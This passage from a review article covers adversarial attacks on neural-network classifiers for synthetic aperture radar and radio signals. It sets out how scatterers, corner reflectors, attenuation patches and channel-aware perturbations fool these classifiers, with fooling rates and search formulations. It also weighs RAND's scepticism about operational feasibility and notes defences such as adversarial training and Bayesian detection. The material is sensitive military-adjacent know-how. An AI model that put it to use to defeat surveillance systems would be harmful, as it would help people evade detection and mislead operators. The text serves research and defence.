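Under the model, an attacker chooses seven numbers for each scatterer instead of changing pixels freely. With three scatterers, the attacker chooses 21 numbers, each within a set range, whereas a digital attacker can choose all 7,744 pixel values in an 88 by 88 image, a common input size for MSTAR classifiers. The number of scatterers and the limits on their parameters replace the perturbation budget.

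The model leaves out height, shadows, and waves that bounce from the vehicle to an added object and back to the radar.

### The 2022 attack and its defence

*Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called SMGAA that is based on this model. SMGAA starts with randomly chosen scatterers on the vehicle or in its shadow, then adjusts their parameters along the gradient of the classifier's loss. It sometimes accepts a step that weakens the attack so that the search does not get stuck.

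The team attacked eight networks with 1,000 MSTAR images that all eight had classified correctly. In white-box attacks, one added scatterer caused errors on 53.7% of images on average, two on 77.1% and three on 87.2%. When the team computed three scatterers on one network and tried them on the others, the average error rate fell to 25.7%.

Added scatterers also survived image processing better than most pixel edits. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, cut PGD's success rate from 42.4% to 3.1% when PGD was limited to the average change per pixel that one scatterer makes. The same filter cut the scatterer's success rate only from 53.7% to 40.1%. But an earlier attack by the same group, which smooths its pixel edits over a local area without using the scattering model, survived filtering even better, with its success rate falling from 80.0% to 69.2%.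 A perturbation may therefore survive filtering because it is smooth and concentrated, whether or not it is physically realistic.

SMGAA's most useful result for a defender came from adversarial training. The team trained one copy of AConvNet, the small network designed for SAR, on images with three adversarial scatterers, using a quick version of the attack. They trained another on PGD examples with a budget of 4/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

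| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

The PGD-trained network would have looked well defended in a standard digital test, but against scatterers it did no better than an undefended network. This is the best evidence for testing against physically shaped changes, because it comes from a direct comparison on one network and one dataset.

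Part of the gap may be due to the size of the perturbations. If every pixel in an 88 by 88 image changes by 4/255, the square root of the summed squared changes is about 1.4, while the average for a single scatterer was 2.9. The PGD-trained network was not trained on perturbations that large, and the experiment does not show how well it would have done if the training perturbations had matched the scatterers in size but not in shape.

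Training on scatterers lowered accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%, so a defender who chose this method would be more exposed to anyone who could edit the data. The network still misclassified more than half of the images with three scatterers, even though the training was designed for this kind of attack.

SMGAA also exposed a weakness in scaling each image by its brightest pixel, as many developers do. One very strong echo makes everything else look dimmer. In a smaller test, allowing a single added scatterer to be half a decibel stronger than the vehicle's brightest point raised the average fooling rate from 45.6% to 69.0%. Scaling all images by a fixed calibration value would remove this effect.

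SMGAA adds the magnitude of the scatterers' image to the magnitude of the original image, but radar echoes in the same cell add as waves. If two echoes each have an amplitude of 0.4, their sum can have any amplitude between 0 and 0.8, and in the X band, moving one reflector by three-quarters of a centimetre can take it from one extreme to the other. Peng and colleagues justify adding magnitudes by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but linearity holds for the complex image, before software discards the phase. The resulting error is small where the original pixel is dark and may be large on the vehicle.

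### Echoes in the radar shadow

SMGAA found many of its most effective scatterer positions in the vehicle's shadow, where a real object could not return a strong echo. Ye and colleagues raised this objection in 2023, along with two others: the shadow moves as the radar moves around the vehicle, and an object lying in it would stay behind when the vehicle drove off.

Their own attack keeps the scatterers on the vehicle by adding a term to the search that rewards positions there, which pulls back any scatterer that drifts off. They compared it with SMGAA on nine classifiers and 100 MSTAR images. When they discarded any scatterer that was not on the vehicle, their attack succeeded much more often than SMGAA.

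Keeping scatterers out of the shadow did little to protect the classifiers, though. Ye and colleagues reported in 2024 that AConvNet's accuracy fell from 97.3% to 47.7% with one scatterer on the vehicle, 15.5% with two and 8.0% with three. SMGAA, which could also use the shadow, had reduced the same design's accuracy to 39.6%, 17.6% and 8.1%. The two teams used different test images and the 2024 version of the network was Bayesian, so small differences mean little, but the restriction barely weakened the attack with two or three scatterers. The objection also applies only to passive objects, not to transmitters.

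The 2024 study was mainly about a defence that uses a Bayesian network, which keeps a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one fixed value. The team ran each image through the network several times with different draws from these ranges and raised an alert when the answers disagreed. The method caught between 81% and 92% of images with added scatterers, at a threshold that also flagged 20% of unaltered images. It then highlighted the pixels most likely to contain the scatterers. The highlighting does not work against PGD, which spreads its changes over the whole image, but the team considered this acceptable because they regard PGD as impractical against SAR.

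A false-alarm rate of 20% is high for a system that is rarely attacked. If one image in a hundred contained adversarial scatterers and the method detected 90% of those images, about 4% of its alerts would be correct. The team also set the threshold using examples of the attack, which a defender may not have.

Others object that even modelling an attack as scatterers on the vehicle is not physically realistic enough. Cui, Duan and colleagues (*SAR-AE-SFP*, 2024) call attacks based on scattering centres "pseudo physics", because such attacks start from one finished image and ignore how the echoes would change as the target moves. A Chinese-language survey of adversarial attacks on SAR target recognition, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, makes a similar criticism.

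Cui and colleagues changed the surface properties of a three-dimensional vehicle model and used a ray-tracing simulator to produce the image. The simulator gives no gradients, so they altered the properties slightly, reran the simulator and measured how much the classifier's loss changed. They report that their attack outperformed digital attacks by over 30% against convolutional networks and over 13% against transformers.

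This accounts for the shape of the vehicle, including shadows and multiple bounces. But the simulator borrows its reflection formulas from optics, and Lemeire and colleagues point out that data on the radar properties of real materials are scarce. The attack also assigns a separate reflectivity to each of thousands of small surface patches. Each value is possible on its own, but a coating that reproduced them all would be very hard to make.

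### SAIPAS and the unknown viewing angle

Most earlier attacks also assume that the attacker knows the direction the radar will view from. The perturbation is computed for one image and tested on that same image. An opponent on the ground would seldom know an aircraft's or satellite's exact viewing angle, so Lemeire and colleagues dropped this assumption in SAIPAS.

SAIPAS uses corner reflectors, which consist of metal plates at right angles and send radar waves back towards their source. For each reflector, the simulation adds up fifteen paths that a wave can take between the plates, with one, two or three bounces. This method has matched laboratory measurements closely. The simulation then generates the signal that the radar would record along its flight path and processes it into an image. The team approximates the picture of a vehicle with reflectors as a sum:

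image(scene + reflectors) ≈ image(scene) + image(reflectors)

The first image on the right is real, from MSTAR, and the second is simulated. For complex images, the sum is a good approximation if waves do not bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. If software adds magnitudes instead, it has the same flaw as the sum in SMGAA.

The search looks for one arrangement that works from many directions. If Iₙ is the MSTAR image from viewing angle n and Rₙ(Θ) is the simulated image of the reflectors from the same angle, it chooses the arrangement Θ that maximises

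(1/N) · Σₙ L(f(Iₙ + Rₙ(Θ)), y)

This is the classifier's average loss over N viewing angles. The team searched using images about 10° apart in azimuth and tested on the rest. Vehicles are not always exactly centred in MSTAR images, so the team also estimated a box around each one to keep the reflectors in the same place relative to the vehicle.

Against AConvNet, with full knowledge of the network, the average fooling rates were as follows.

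| Reflectors | What the attacker knows about the viewing angle | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four, arranged by the search | Nothing | 69.1% |
| Four, arranged at random with the same coverage | Nothing | 7.4% |
| Three, arranged by the search | Nothing | 40.7% |
| Eight, arranged by the search | Nothing | 82.2% |
| One, arranged by the search | The angle to within 45° | 47.3% |
| One, arranged by the search | The exact angle | 99.2% |

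The random arrangement served as a control. It added as many bright points to the images, facing as many directions, yet the classifier still recognised the vehicle more than nine times out of ten. The loss of accuracy therefore came from a weakness specific to the network, not simply from added clutter. An opponent without access to the classifier, or a good substitute for it, would achieve little by scattering reflectors.

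Some substitute networks did work. Reflector arrangements computed on AConvNet fooled another network, AlexNet, on 76.9% of images, a higher rate than on AConvNet itself. Arrangements computed on other networks transferred less well, and MobileNetV2 was consistently the hardest to fool.

The last row of the table shows how much knowing the angle had helped earlier attacks, because there the team tested the reflector on the single image they had used to place it. SMGAA also assumed a known angle, and it fooled AConvNet on 60.4% of images with one scatterer. Lemeire and colleagues advise against comparing such numbers, since studies of physical attacks limit and simulate the added objects in different ways, and an overly generous attacker model can make a high success rate trivial. A pixel budget has faults, but it sets the same limit for every study.

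A rate of 69.1% also means that nearly a third of the views still gave the right label. SAIPAS tests a classifier that takes one image at a time, but an aircraft that imaged the vehicle from several directions would often get at least one correct label, and disagreement between the views would be a warning.

The simulation does not model shadowing, so a reflector stays visible even when the vehicle stands between it and the radar. This favours the attacker and recalls the criticism of SMGAA. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation may therefore overstate how many directions the reflectors cover. They also note that the search may choose positions that would block a vehicle's sensors or moving parts, and that the arrangement is no longer optimal if the vehicle moves relative to its background.

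### A patch that removes energy

In *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026) attack detectors, which must find objects in a larger scene and draw boxes around them. Their patch subtracts brightness from the area around a ship, whereas reflectors add bright points. When searching for a patch, they tie its average strength to the brightness of that area, so that the result looks like a slightly dimmer ship rather than a foreign object.

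In a test on 100 images from a public set of SAR ship images, the patch lowered the YOLOv5 detector's mAP50 score from 97.9 to 37.2 out of 100. This score combines missed ships, false alarms and the accuracy of the boxes. The share of ships missed rose from 4% to 41%. False alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to about one per image, and this increase might alert an operator that something was wrong.

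The best of three older patch attacks, all designed for photographs, lowered the score to 64.0. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the team placed the older patches at random but used the correct labels to place its own patches on the ships.

All of this was digital. The team expects that a jammer could produce the patch by sending a signal that combines with the ship's echo, but they did not simulate such a signal. To dim an echo, the added signal has to arrive out of phase with it. If the two are equally strong and the phase is off by a sixth of a cycle, the combined echo is as strong as the original. In the X band, that is an error of about 2.5 mm in distance. A moving ship has thousands of reflecting points, so holding that accuracy throughout the time the radar collects its pulses would be extremely difficult. Subtracting a patch from an image is therefore much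 harder to carry out physically than adding a reflector.

### No demonstration in flight

Supporters of this view have not yet met the standard they set for digital attacks, because none of the SAR attacks described above has been tested against a real radar in flight. Lemeire and colleagues tested SAIPAS only in simulation, and they note that a physical test would add complications such as deviations from the planned flight path, rough surfaces and background clutter. Ye and colleagues simulated their scatterers on MSTAR images. The SMGAA team planned to validate their method in the real world, but published only simulations in 2022. Work on jammers is at the same stage. *基于有源干扰机的SAR智能识别对抗方法*, a study of an active jammer against SAR recognition, used simulated echoes and MSTAR.

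Researchers rely on MSTAR because testing an attack from all directions requires many images of the same scene from closely spaced angles, which other public datasets lack. Lemeire and colleagues cite six earlier studies of physical attacks that also used it. But in the version used for SAIPAS, all the images of a vehicle type show one vehicle in one place. SAIPAS therefore arranges reflectors for a particular tank on a particular piece of ground, then tests them on other views of the same tank and ground. Nobody knows how well the arrangement would work on another tank of the same type or on different ground. The classifiers were trained on equally narrow data, in which the background partly reveals the vehicle type. A classifier trained on more varied images might have different weaknesses.

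Researchers using MSTAR must also rely partly on judgement to set the strength of the attack, because the images use a relative brightness scale that does not show how bright a reflector of a given size would appear. Lemeire and colleagues chose a value that kept the reflectors' brightness within the range of a vehicle's own strong echoes. This choice is reasonable, but the fooling rate depends on it.

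The attacker in SAIPAS knows the radar's technical specifications but not its viewing angle. Even the researchers, who had MSTAR's documentation, had to estimate several specifications from similar radars. Peng and colleagues, in their 2024 work on simulated images, write that designing a physical perturbation requires detailed knowledge of the imaging geometry, the reflective properties of the target and its surroundings, and the radar's settings, including the algorithm that forms the image. How much the need for this knowledge protects a defender probably depends on the attack method. A corner reflector looks bright to many different radars. In SMGAA's tests, a scatterer's position mattered much more to the attack's success than its assumed frequency dependence, which made no difference. A jammer has to match the radar's signal closely, and the radio channel also distorts its transmission.

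Researchers have gone further with short-range radars, which are cheap and easy to test. In *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022), transmitted signals alone made real car radars report moving objects that did not exist. The attack deceived the radars' ordinary signal processing, so it did not need a weakness in a neural network. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, notes that many such attacks depended on precise knowledge of the radar's settings or on synchronising with it. It also describes a later system, MadRadar, that estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time, so a defender should not count on keeping them secret. But results from car radars are hard to extend to SAR. A car radar can be tested repeatedly from metres away, while a SAR test needs an aircraft or satellite, and the deception has to hold throughout a long series of pulses.

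An experiment with ultra-wideband radar, another short-range type, gives more direct evidence that an attack must obey the physics of the sensor. In *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems* (2022), existing attacks worked very well in simulation but failed once the adversarial noise was slightly out of sync with the radar's signal. The researchers then designed noise that tolerated such delays and survived filtering, and the attack worked again. Adversarial training made this attack less effective but did not stop it.

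## The case that attacks on the network add little to existing military threats

Armies jammed radars, set out decoys and hid vehicles long before anyone trained a neural network on radar images. A jammer that swamps a receiver with noise can defeat any recognition software as well as a human analyst. Some defence researchers therefore doubt that an opponent would bother to design a change that fools only the network. They judge an adversarial attack by what it adds to the simpler measures already available to the opponent.

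Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) at RAND, a US research organisation, state this view most fully in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects are mostly impractical and pose less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic papers imply. They finished the work in August 2021, before most of the radar attacks described above appeared. Others in defence were more alarmed. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called the paper's subject a threat to NATO missions because nobody had designed machine-learning methods to face an intelligent opponent.

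### Hiding one object from three sensors

The RAND team imagined a defender using cameras, SAR and intercepted radio signals to search for a valuable enemy object. AI software examines the recordings, because people have time for only a small share of them, and human reviewers then check what the software finds. The enemy wants the software to miss the object.

The team left digital attacks out of this scenario. An opponent who can alter data inside the defender's computers can also do more destructive things there. Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories similarly write in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) that, given access, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than attacks computed from gradients. An intruder could change the model's weights, slow the model down or flood its operators with false alarms.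 But Smith and Ingram also note that AI gives intruders new targets that traditional security assessments often miss. A National Academies report, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), treats strong cyber defence as the first line of defence against probably most adversarial attacks, but also advises the US Air Force to attack the AI component during testing.

The team first tested physical attacks on cameras by fixing printed adversarial patches to a Jeep and filming it from a drone. Patches added digitally had reduced the scores of three object detectors to nearly zero, but the printed ones worked only while the drone flew below about 30 metres, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. The team estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at surveillance distances.

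They also calculated that, at 30 frames a second, a patch that worked on 99% of video frames would still let the detector find the vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that fools the detector in one frame will probably fool it in the next, and the gaps between detections could be much longer.

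The argument about distance does not apply to SAR, because its resolution need not get coarser as the radar moves away. A small corner reflector can also return as strong an echo as a much larger object. Zhang and colleagues accepted that reflectors are cheap, portable and plausible to use.

Their other main objection was that an attacker needs to know a lot about the defender's model. They tested this by using FGSM against a small network that classifies the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10, a public dataset of ten kinds of object.

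| What the attacker knows | Network's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73 |
| Everything, including the weights | 8 |
| Training data and network design | 10 |
| Network design only | 15 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| None of these | 18 |

The attacker's lack of knowledge made the attack only slightly less effective here, which weakens the objection. The team suspected this was because CIFAR-10 is so uniform that the attacker's substitute network closely resembled the defender's. Lack of knowledge can be a greater handicap in radar. When Peng and colleagues gave the attacker only simulated SAR images, PGD's success rate fell by half, although a better substitute network reversed most of that drop.

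### Reflectors and a SAR detector

For SAR, the team trained RetinaNet, a standard object detector, on MSTAR vehicle images pasted into larger radar scenes. The detector had to find each vehicle and name its type. The team then simulated the echo of a small corner reflector and added it to the scenes.

They scored the detector by mean average precision. For each vehicle type, software ranks the detections from most to least confident and works down the list. At each point it calculates the precision p, which is the share of detections so far that are correct, and the recall r, which is the share of all the vehicles found so far. The average precision is

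AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

and the final score is the mean over the ten types. A detection counts as correct only if both the box and the type are right.

| Test scenes | Mean average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
| A reflector on each vehicle | 32 |
| A reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that hiding a vehicle with reflectors is a poor tactic. Retraining the network removed nearly all the damage. The reflectors also show up as bright points, which simple image processing can find without AI, and the defender could then send a camera to look.

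However, the experiment does not compare a tailored attack with a crude one, because the reflector was at the centre of every vehicle regardless of the network's weaknesses. The team tried to optimise the positions of three reflectors, but the search method they borrowed kept getting stuck. They then tried every position in a few images, but published no score for the result. The SAIPAS simulations did make the comparison. Four reflectors arranged by a search fooled the classifier about nine times as often as four arranged at random.

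Mean average precision also combines two kinds of failure, so a fall from 57% to 32% could mean that the detector missed many vehicles or that it found them but gave the wrong type. Only the missed vehicles are hidden, because a mislabelled one may still reach a reviewer, who might correct it.

The RAND team studied only hiding and left deception for later work, partly for lack of time and money. Its conclusion therefore does not cover most of the SAR attacks in earlier sections, which deceive a classifier into mistaking one vehicle type for another. An opponent might want a missile launcher to pass as a lorry, or a cheap decoy to pass as a tank.

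The evidence that conventional means are cheaper and more reliable is also limited for radar. The team considered radar-absorbing paint, interference from power lines and hiding behind larger objects, and judged all three operationally infeasible. They expected large reflectors could cover an object completely but did not test this, and noted that the reflectors would not be mobile.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an opponent whose transmitter can place false echoes anywhere in a SAR image can fool analysts as well as software, and so has no reason to settle for noise that fools only the software. This is a serious objection to attacks that depend on a jammer, such as the attenuation patch for ships. But for radar, their comparison with jamming is expert judgement, because they did not test a transmitter. They noted that the technique requires very accurate tracking of the radar, and left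 its effectiveness to a specialised study.

Fooling people also matters less in RAND's own scenario than this reasoning suggests, because the human reviewers see mainly what the software has flagged. If the software misses an object, probably nobody looks at it. An attack that fools only the software would be enough, and it might attract less attention than jamming, which often alerts the defender to interference.

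### Tailored noise against plain static

The team compared tailored and crude attacks on intercepted speech. They chose speech because many public recordings exist and using it kept the work unclassified. They did not study intercepted radar signals.

The target was a network that identifies a speaker from a list of known voices, tested on recordings of 100 people speaking Mandarin. The tailored attack used a method by Carlini and Wagner that adds noise too faint for a listener to notice. The crude alternatives were turning the volume down, adding static and lowering the sampling rate.

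| Change to the recording | Speakers correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Lower volume | 75 |
| Tailored noise | 70 |
| Static | 56 |
| Sampling rate 10% lower | 32 |

On these figures, an opponent would gain more from a slightly worse recording than from a sophisticated attack, but the attack was designed for a different task. Carlini and Wagner built it to make transcription software write down a false sentence, and when the team used it that way, they confirmed that it could succeed every time. The fall from 82% to 70% is therefore a side effect on the speaker-identification network. A fair comparison would need noise computed against that network.

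The team described an existing attack on speech systems, FAKEBOB, which needs only the target's answers to queries and succeeded 70–100% of the time when loudspeakers played the altered speech to a microphone. They pointed out that researchers usually run such tests in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker beside the microphone. Even so, they thought attacks on speech systems might be approaching military relevance, a more cautious conclusion than they reached for SAR.

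When the team plotted statistical features of the recordings, those with tailored noise were also much harder to tell from unaltered ones, while each crude change formed a separate cluster. A defender with a large collection of normal recordings could therefore detect the crude changes more easily. The defender could also train the network on speech at many sampling rates, which might remove the most damaging effect in the table. Static and poor sampling are distribution shifts that bad equipment can cause even without an attack, so developers have reason to prepare for them anyway.

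In a further test, the RAND team sent tailored and unaltered recordings over a small radio. The received speech contained so much static that the transcription software failed on both. The team cite this as a sign that the attack is hard to use in practice, but the test does not show whether the perturbation would survive a link clear enough for the software to transcribe unaltered speech.

### Whether retraining is enough

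The sceptical case depends heavily on defenders being able to repair their models. Zhang and colleagues argue that a defender who discovers an attack can easily train the model against it, so the attack works only once. They compare this with the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radios and radars, and the advantage went to the side that first noticed and replaced a defeated device. They estimate that developing a fix for an AI system takes days to weeks and installing new software takes hours.

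The recovery from 32% to 56% shows that retraining can remove the effect of one fixed change. But the team did not move the reflector afterwards, add more reflectors or search for new positions that fooled the retrained network. They also reported no score for the retrained network on scenes without reflectors, so it is unknown whether retraining worsened performance on them.

The SMGAA experiments suggest that optimised changes are harder to counter by retraining. Training AConvNet on adversarial scatterers only partly protected it against them, and training it on PGD examples barely helped. Retraining therefore seems to work well against an attack that the opponent repeats, less well against one that the opponent keeps optimising, and perhaps not at all against a kind the model was not trained on.

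The defender also has to notice the attack first. The team admit that this is difficult when the attack is meant to hide something, since a successful attack produces no detection to examine. They say how long discovery takes depends partly on luck and on how often people check the recordings. Retraining a SAR system also requires suitable radar images, which someone must collect from the air or simulate well.

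The team also tested keeping spare models, so that a defender could replace one whose weights an opponent had stolen. They split the CIFAR-10 training data into three parts and trained a separate model on each. With less training data, these models were more fragile. When an attacker had no inside knowledge, their accuracy was 10–12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. The team recommend spares only when an opponent is likely to steal the model.

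### Combining sensors

A printed patch that fools a camera does not affect a SAR image or a radio receiver. Attacks so far had each worked on only one kind of sensor, so Zhang and colleagues expect that combining cameras, SAR and radio receivers would defeat most attacks. They examined a 2018 accident instead of running an experiment. A self-driving Uber test car with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) had killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona.

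The car's software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds. Each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it never had enough history to predict that she would cross the car's path. The team conclude that several sensors can fail on the same unusual object, so a majority vote may be wrong. They recommend software that keeps a continuous record of each object even when its label changes.

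*Autonomous Sensor Management and Sensor Counter Deception Phase 2* (2025), a call for proposals from Britain's Defence and Security Accelerator and the government laboratory Dstl, describes current fusion software as built largely for benign environments and unfit for targets that hide or misrepresent themselves. The call offers up to £1 million for systems that can detect such deception, with demonstrations due by the end of 2027.

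This weakens RAND's argument about sensor fusion but supports part of the sceptical case. The call is about deception in general, so armies evidently still have trouble with older methods of deception, whether or not anyone attacks a neural network.

### Newer US assessments

The US defence research agency DARPA agrees with RAND that attacks on AI remain unproven in the field. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian (2025) told prospective contractors that nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings. On its *SABER* programme page, however, DARPA calls the security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown" rather than low, because the military has little ability to test systems already in use.

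SABER aims to build a red team, a group that plays the opponent, that can combine physical objects, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine such methods. RAND mostly treated jamming and adversarial attacks as alternatives, but an opponent could use both, for instance by jamming one sensor so that the defender relies on another whose software is easier to fool.

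Bastian proposed to score the red team by

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

In the first exercise, P is an autonomous ground vehicle's average speed under attack divided by its speed without one. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the weights θ add up to one. Suppose the weights are equal and an attack slows the vehicle to 60% of its normal speed, with T = 0.5 and C = 0.4. Then R is 2. If T and C are both 0.15 instead, R rises to 3.3. An attack therefore scores higher when it is quicker and cheaper to produce, which is central to RAND's argument.

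SABER will not settle RAND's comparison, however, because it excludes the ordinary effects of jamming and cyber attacks. A red team may use electronic warfare to make the AI fail, but the programme will not measure whether jamming the vehicle would have been cheaper. The exercises also offer little evidence on radar recognition, because the planned ground vehicle uses radar as one of several sensors for driving, and the drone in the second exercise relies on ordinary and possibly thermal cameras. Kitware (2026), a software company developing physical attacks for the programme, announced its two-year contract in May 2026, so the work should continue into 2028.

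## Whether attacks on radio signals survive transmission and reception

The debate over whether attacks work outside the computer is most developed for networks that classify radio signals. Some of these networks do modulation classification. Others do emitter identification, which means recognising an individual transmitter by the characteristic distortions that tiny hardware imperfections cause in its signal. An opponent normally has to fool such a network by radio, because the network is inside someone else's receiver.

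### The received signal

Suppose a transmitter adds a perturbation δ to its own signal x to mislead an eavesdropper. The eavesdropper receives

r = H(x + δ) + n

where H is the effect of the channel, meaning everything that happens to the wave on its way, and n is noise. If a separate transmitter sends the perturbation, it reaches the receiver by a different path, and the equation becomes

r = Hₛx + Hₐδ + n

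In a digital attack, the attacker adds δ after reception, so the classifier gets exactly the perturbation the attacker computed. In a transmitted attack, the classifier gets Hₐδ, which may be quite different from δ.

When echoes from buildings and terrain overlap with the direct signal, the resulting fading changes the strength and phase of the perturbation. Phase matters because attackers align the perturbation with the gradient of the classifier's loss. If fading rotates the perturbation's phase by an angle θ relative to the signal, the increase in loss is multiplied by cos θ, to a first approximation. A rotation of 60° halves the effect, 90° removes it, and 180° makes the correct answer more likely.

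A timing offset arises because the receiver does not have the exact start time of a transmission. Classifiers process a signal in short windows, such as the 128-sample windows in RadioML 2016.10A. If the window starts a few samples early or late, each value of the perturbation falls at a different position in the window from the one intended.

Motion or mismatched clocks cause a frequency offset, which makes the phase drift. An offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate rotates the phase by 46° over 128 samples. If the signal and the perturbation come from the same transmitter, they drift together, but the network still receives different samples from those the attacker used to compute the perturbation.

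Receivers also filter out frequencies outside the band they are tuned to. FGSM perturbations jump between two values, and these jumps contain high frequencies that the filter may remove.

Researchers state a perturbation's strength in decibels, relative to either the signal or the noise. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal has 1% of its power. At an SNR of 10 dB, the noise has 10% of the signal's power, so the perturbation is ten times weaker than the noise, or 10 dB below it. In decibels, the ratios add:

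perturbation-to-noise ratio = perturbation-to-signal ratio + SNR = −20 dB + 10 dB = −10 dB

If the channel weakens the perturbation by 10 dB more than it weakens the signal, the perturbation arrives 20 dB below the noise.

A perturbation weaker than the noise can still do harm, because noise pushes the samples in random directions and most of its effects on the loss cancel out. If an attacker shifts each of N values in the direction that raises the loss, in proportion to its influence, the combined effect is about √N times the typical effect of random noise with the same power. A window of 128 I/Q samples contains 256 numbers, which gives a factor of 16. Noise would need 256 times the power, or 24 dB more, to have the same effect. This estimate treats the network as linear, and the advantages found in experiments vary widely.

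### Less power than random noise

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, attacked a small convolutional network trained on RadioML 2016.10A. For each signal, they searched for the weakest perturbation that would make the network choose a given wrong modulation type, repeated this for every wrong type, and used the weakest perturbation they found. When the perturbation was about as strong as the noise, the network misclassified every signal at all three SNRs they tested.

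An attacker has to know the signal in advance to compute such a perturbation. Sadeghi and Larsson therefore also looked for a universal perturbation, one that works on many signals. They computed gradients for a sample of signals and used principal component analysis to find the direction these gradients had most in common. With power 10 dB below the signal's, this perturbation halved the network's accuracy and did much more damage than random noise of the same power. A version computed on a different network worked nearly as well, even after a random shift in time.

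The shift was circular, so values pushed off the end of the window reappeared at the start. This is a fair model of a transmitter that repeats the perturbation continuously. But the perturbation was added directly to the received samples, without fading, frequency offset or filtering, as if Hₐ were 1. The results therefore show how little power an attacker needs at the classifier's input, but not how much they would have to transmit.

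### The cost to the intended receiver

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal to evade an eavesdropper still has to get its message to the intended receiver. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (Flowers, Buehrer and Headley, 2019) therefore proposed also judging such attacks by the bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver decodes wrongly. In work on photographs, the equivalent test is whether a human viewer still sees the same content.

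The attacker computed FGSM perturbations with full knowledge of the eavesdropper's network. In a digital attack, a perturbation 10 dB below the signal pushed the network's accuracy below random guessing. Random noise needed about six times as much power (8 dB more) to do the same. A further simulation added the perturbations at the transmitter and passed the signals through a noisy channel.

The results depended on the modulation. With binary phase-shift keying, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to nearly zero with no noticeable rise in bit errors, but only at SNRs above 15 dB. This perturbation had 40% of the signal's power, so it was small only in that the intended receiver could tolerate it. With a perturbation 8 dB below the signal, the transmitter had to raise its power by about 2 dB, or nearly 60%, to match the bit error rate of an unperturbed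 signal at an SNR of 10 dB. An eavesdropper receiving at an SNR of 10 dB still recognised the modulation a fifth of the time.

Denser modulation schemes tolerate less distortion. In 16QAM, which varies both amplitude and phase to send four bits at a time, a perturbation 4 dB below the signal corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise. In many conditions, an attack that strong would disrupt the intended receiver more than the eavesdropper.

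Timing and frequency offsets also helped the eavesdropper. Moving the window by four samples, or half a symbol, raised its accuracy by 20% for a perturbation 12 dB below the signal. A frequency offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate raised accuracy by about 10%, although the network had learned to handle offsets ten times larger in ordinary signals. FGSM fits each value of the perturbation to one particular window, which probably explains why shifts weakened it more than they weakened the universal perturbation.

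Flowers and colleagues warned that filters, amplifiers and the converters that digitise the signal could also distort a perturbation, but they did not test these effects. A later study, *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), included a filter based on the Fourier transform in its experiments on perturbations that hide a signal's modulation from an eavesdropper.

### Attacks that allow for the channel

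Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, simulated an attacker at a separate transmitter, with fading, loss of strength over distance and shadowing by obstacles on the path to the receiver. They used the same dataset and network design as Sadeghi and Larsson. When they sent the 2018 attack through this channel at an SNR of 10 dB, it did almost no damage at low power, because the channel had changed its strength and phase.

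An attacker who knows the channel can correct for it by dividing each value of the perturbation by the channel's effect on it, h. The intended perturbation then arrives, but most of the power goes to the samples that the channel weakens most. Kim and colleagues did better by multiplying each value by the complex conjugate, h*, instead. The channel then multiplies it by h, and since h·h* = |h|² is a positive number, the value arrives with the right phase. More of the power also goes to the samples that the channel weakens least. Attacks designed this way greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy.

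Knowing the channel helped the attacker more than knowing the signal. A universal perturbation based on 40 earlier signals and the exact channel did more damage than an attack that used the exact signal but only the channel's statistics. This favours the defender, because an attacker normally gets no help from the opponent's receiver in measuring the channel, and the channel changes when either side moves. An attacker who knew neither the exact channel nor the target's design, and used a substitute network with an extra layer, did about as poorly at high power as one who ignored the channel.

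Kim and colleagues also simulated two receivers with different channels. A perturbation computed for the first receiver's channel had no effect on the second receiver. One computed for both channels together fooled both receivers, but the attacker had to know both channels to design it.

The simulation made the attack easier by assuming that the perturbation arrived perfectly synchronised with the signal. It also multiplied each sample of the perturbation separately, so it could not represent echoes that arrive late enough to spill over into later samples, as real ones can.

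### Tests on real transmitters

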